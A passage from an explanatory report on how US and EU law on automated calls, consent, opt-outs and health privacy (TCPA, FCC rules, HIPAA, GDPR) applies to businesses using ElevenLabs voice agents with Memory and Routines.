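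The clinic's waiting list is simpler because Amira gave her number so that the clinic could tell her about an earlier appointment, and the FCC has generally treated giving a number for a purpose as consent to calls for that purpose. A line on the form about automated calls would still be sensible, because the US Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. A judge could therefore take a narrower view of consent, or a different view of AI voices.

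The rules on withdrawing consent changed on 25 November 2026. As the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), a business can now treat an opt-out from one kind of informational call as applying only to that kind. For example, a patient who opts out of billing reminders can still get appointment reminders. But an opt-out in response to a marketing call ends all marketing calls from that business.

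A business can also choose a single way to opt out, such as a spoken or keypad option during the call or a website, provided it discloses this clearly. If it doesn't choose one, it has to accept any reasonable method. Suppose the moving customer says "and please stop having the robot ring me" in the middle of a billing question. An agent with Memory might save this as a preference, but a Routine that never reads the memory record would still ring him. The request should therefore go straight to the list that every Routine checks before it dials.

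Consent doesn't pass to the next owner of a phone number. If Ben gives up his number and a stranger gets it, Ben's place on the waiting list doesn't entitle the clinic to call the stranger. If the agent calls an old number from a memory record, the clinic could therefore owe damages under the TCPA, which allows $500 per call, or up to $1,500 for a deliberate violation.

More changes may follow. The FCC is considering how quickly businesses must act on opt-outs, and the final round of comments is due on 28 December. In September 2024, the FCC (2024) also proposed to define AI-generated calls and write new rules for them, but Wiley's summary of the recent changes doesn't include any such rules. In October 2026, a conservative group asked the FCC to exempt political calls from the consent rule, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). That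 exemption wouldn't help a clinic or lender.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for calls made by automated calling systems only when the calls are for marketing. A service call about the customer's own phone line falls mainly under the GDPR.

### Reminding a patient about an appointment

A September draft of the new opt-out rules, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), gives medical appointment reminders as an example of useful informational calls. An existing exemption lets healthcare providers make some of these calls to mobile phones without consent. Each call must be free for the patient, last no more than a minute and contain no marketing or billing, and the provider can make at most one a day and three a week. An agent that answers a question about parking and then reschedules the appointment will easily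 take longer than a minute, so the provider should get consent anyway.

HIPAA also limits what the agent can reveal. A reminder counts as part of treatment, so the clinic can make one without the patient's authorisation. But if her teenage son answers, "your appointment is on Thursday at 9:30" reveals much less than "your scan is on Thursday at 9:30". The US health department allows clinics to leave reminders on answering machines but advises them to limit the details. The FCC requires callers to identify themselves, which is a problem for a fertility clinic whose name reveals the reason for the visit. The clinic must give its registered business name, which may be more discreet than the name it uses publicly.

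Patients can also ask a clinic to contact them in a particular way, and the clinic has to accommodate reasonable requests. If a patient says "never ring the house phone", the clinic should store that in the patient's main record, where every Routine will have access to it. The agent shouldn't treat it as an ordinary preference that expires after 90 days.

If ElevenLabs handles patient information for the clinic, it becomes a business associate under HIPAA. The two need a written agreement that limits how ElevenLabs uses the data and requires it to report breaches. ElevenLabs also requires such agents to run in Zero Retention Mode, which may prevent them from using Memory at all. If the clinic instead keeps memory records on its own server, and staff or agents use them to make decisions about patients, the patients can probably demand copies.

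HIPAA covers healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that work for them, so it doesn't apply to a phone company whose customer mentions chemotherapy while explaining a late payment. In Germany, the same remark would fall under the GDPR's stricter rule for health data.

### What ElevenLabs and the business each have to do

The TCPA holds whoever makes or initiates an outbound call responsible for it. The FCC has traditionally considered who takes the steps needed to place the call and how closely others are involved. A clinic that picks the patients, writes the message and switches on the Routine is the obvious caller. ElevenLabs would have a weaker defense if its software chose whom to call, or if the company knew that a customer was making illegal calls and let them continue.

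| Situation | Duties of the business | Duties of ElevenLabs | Unsettled point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a European caller | Choose a legal basis and time limit, answer requests | Follow instructions, help with requests, report breaches | Whether Memory will give the business enough control |
| AI notice in Europe | Keep the notice in the greeting | Design the system so that callers are informed | Whether the business is also a provider |
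| Voice recognition in Illinois | Get a written release before collecting voiceprints | Comply as well if it collects or holds them | Whether separating speakers creates a voiceprint |
| Call from California | Get consent to the AI vendor's role | Avoid using calls for its own purposes without consent | Whether capability is enough, or only actual use |
| US call started by a Routine | Get consent, identify itself, honour opt-outs | Avoid taking part in illegal calls | How far a platform can go before it counts as the caller |
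| US patient reminder | Sign an agreement with ElevenLabs, limit what the agent reveals | Protect patient data under that agreement | Whether Memory can work in Zero Retention Mode |

A contract between ElevenLabs and its customer can decide which company pays, but the caller hasn't signed it. If a phone company's agent reads out a caller's new address to his former partner, he can complain about the phone company whatever ElevenLabs has promised it. A large phone company can negotiate for compensation from ElevenLabs, but a small shop on a standard plan probably has to accept ElevenLabs' terms, so it has more reason to avoid storing anything about callers that it couldn't justify keeping.
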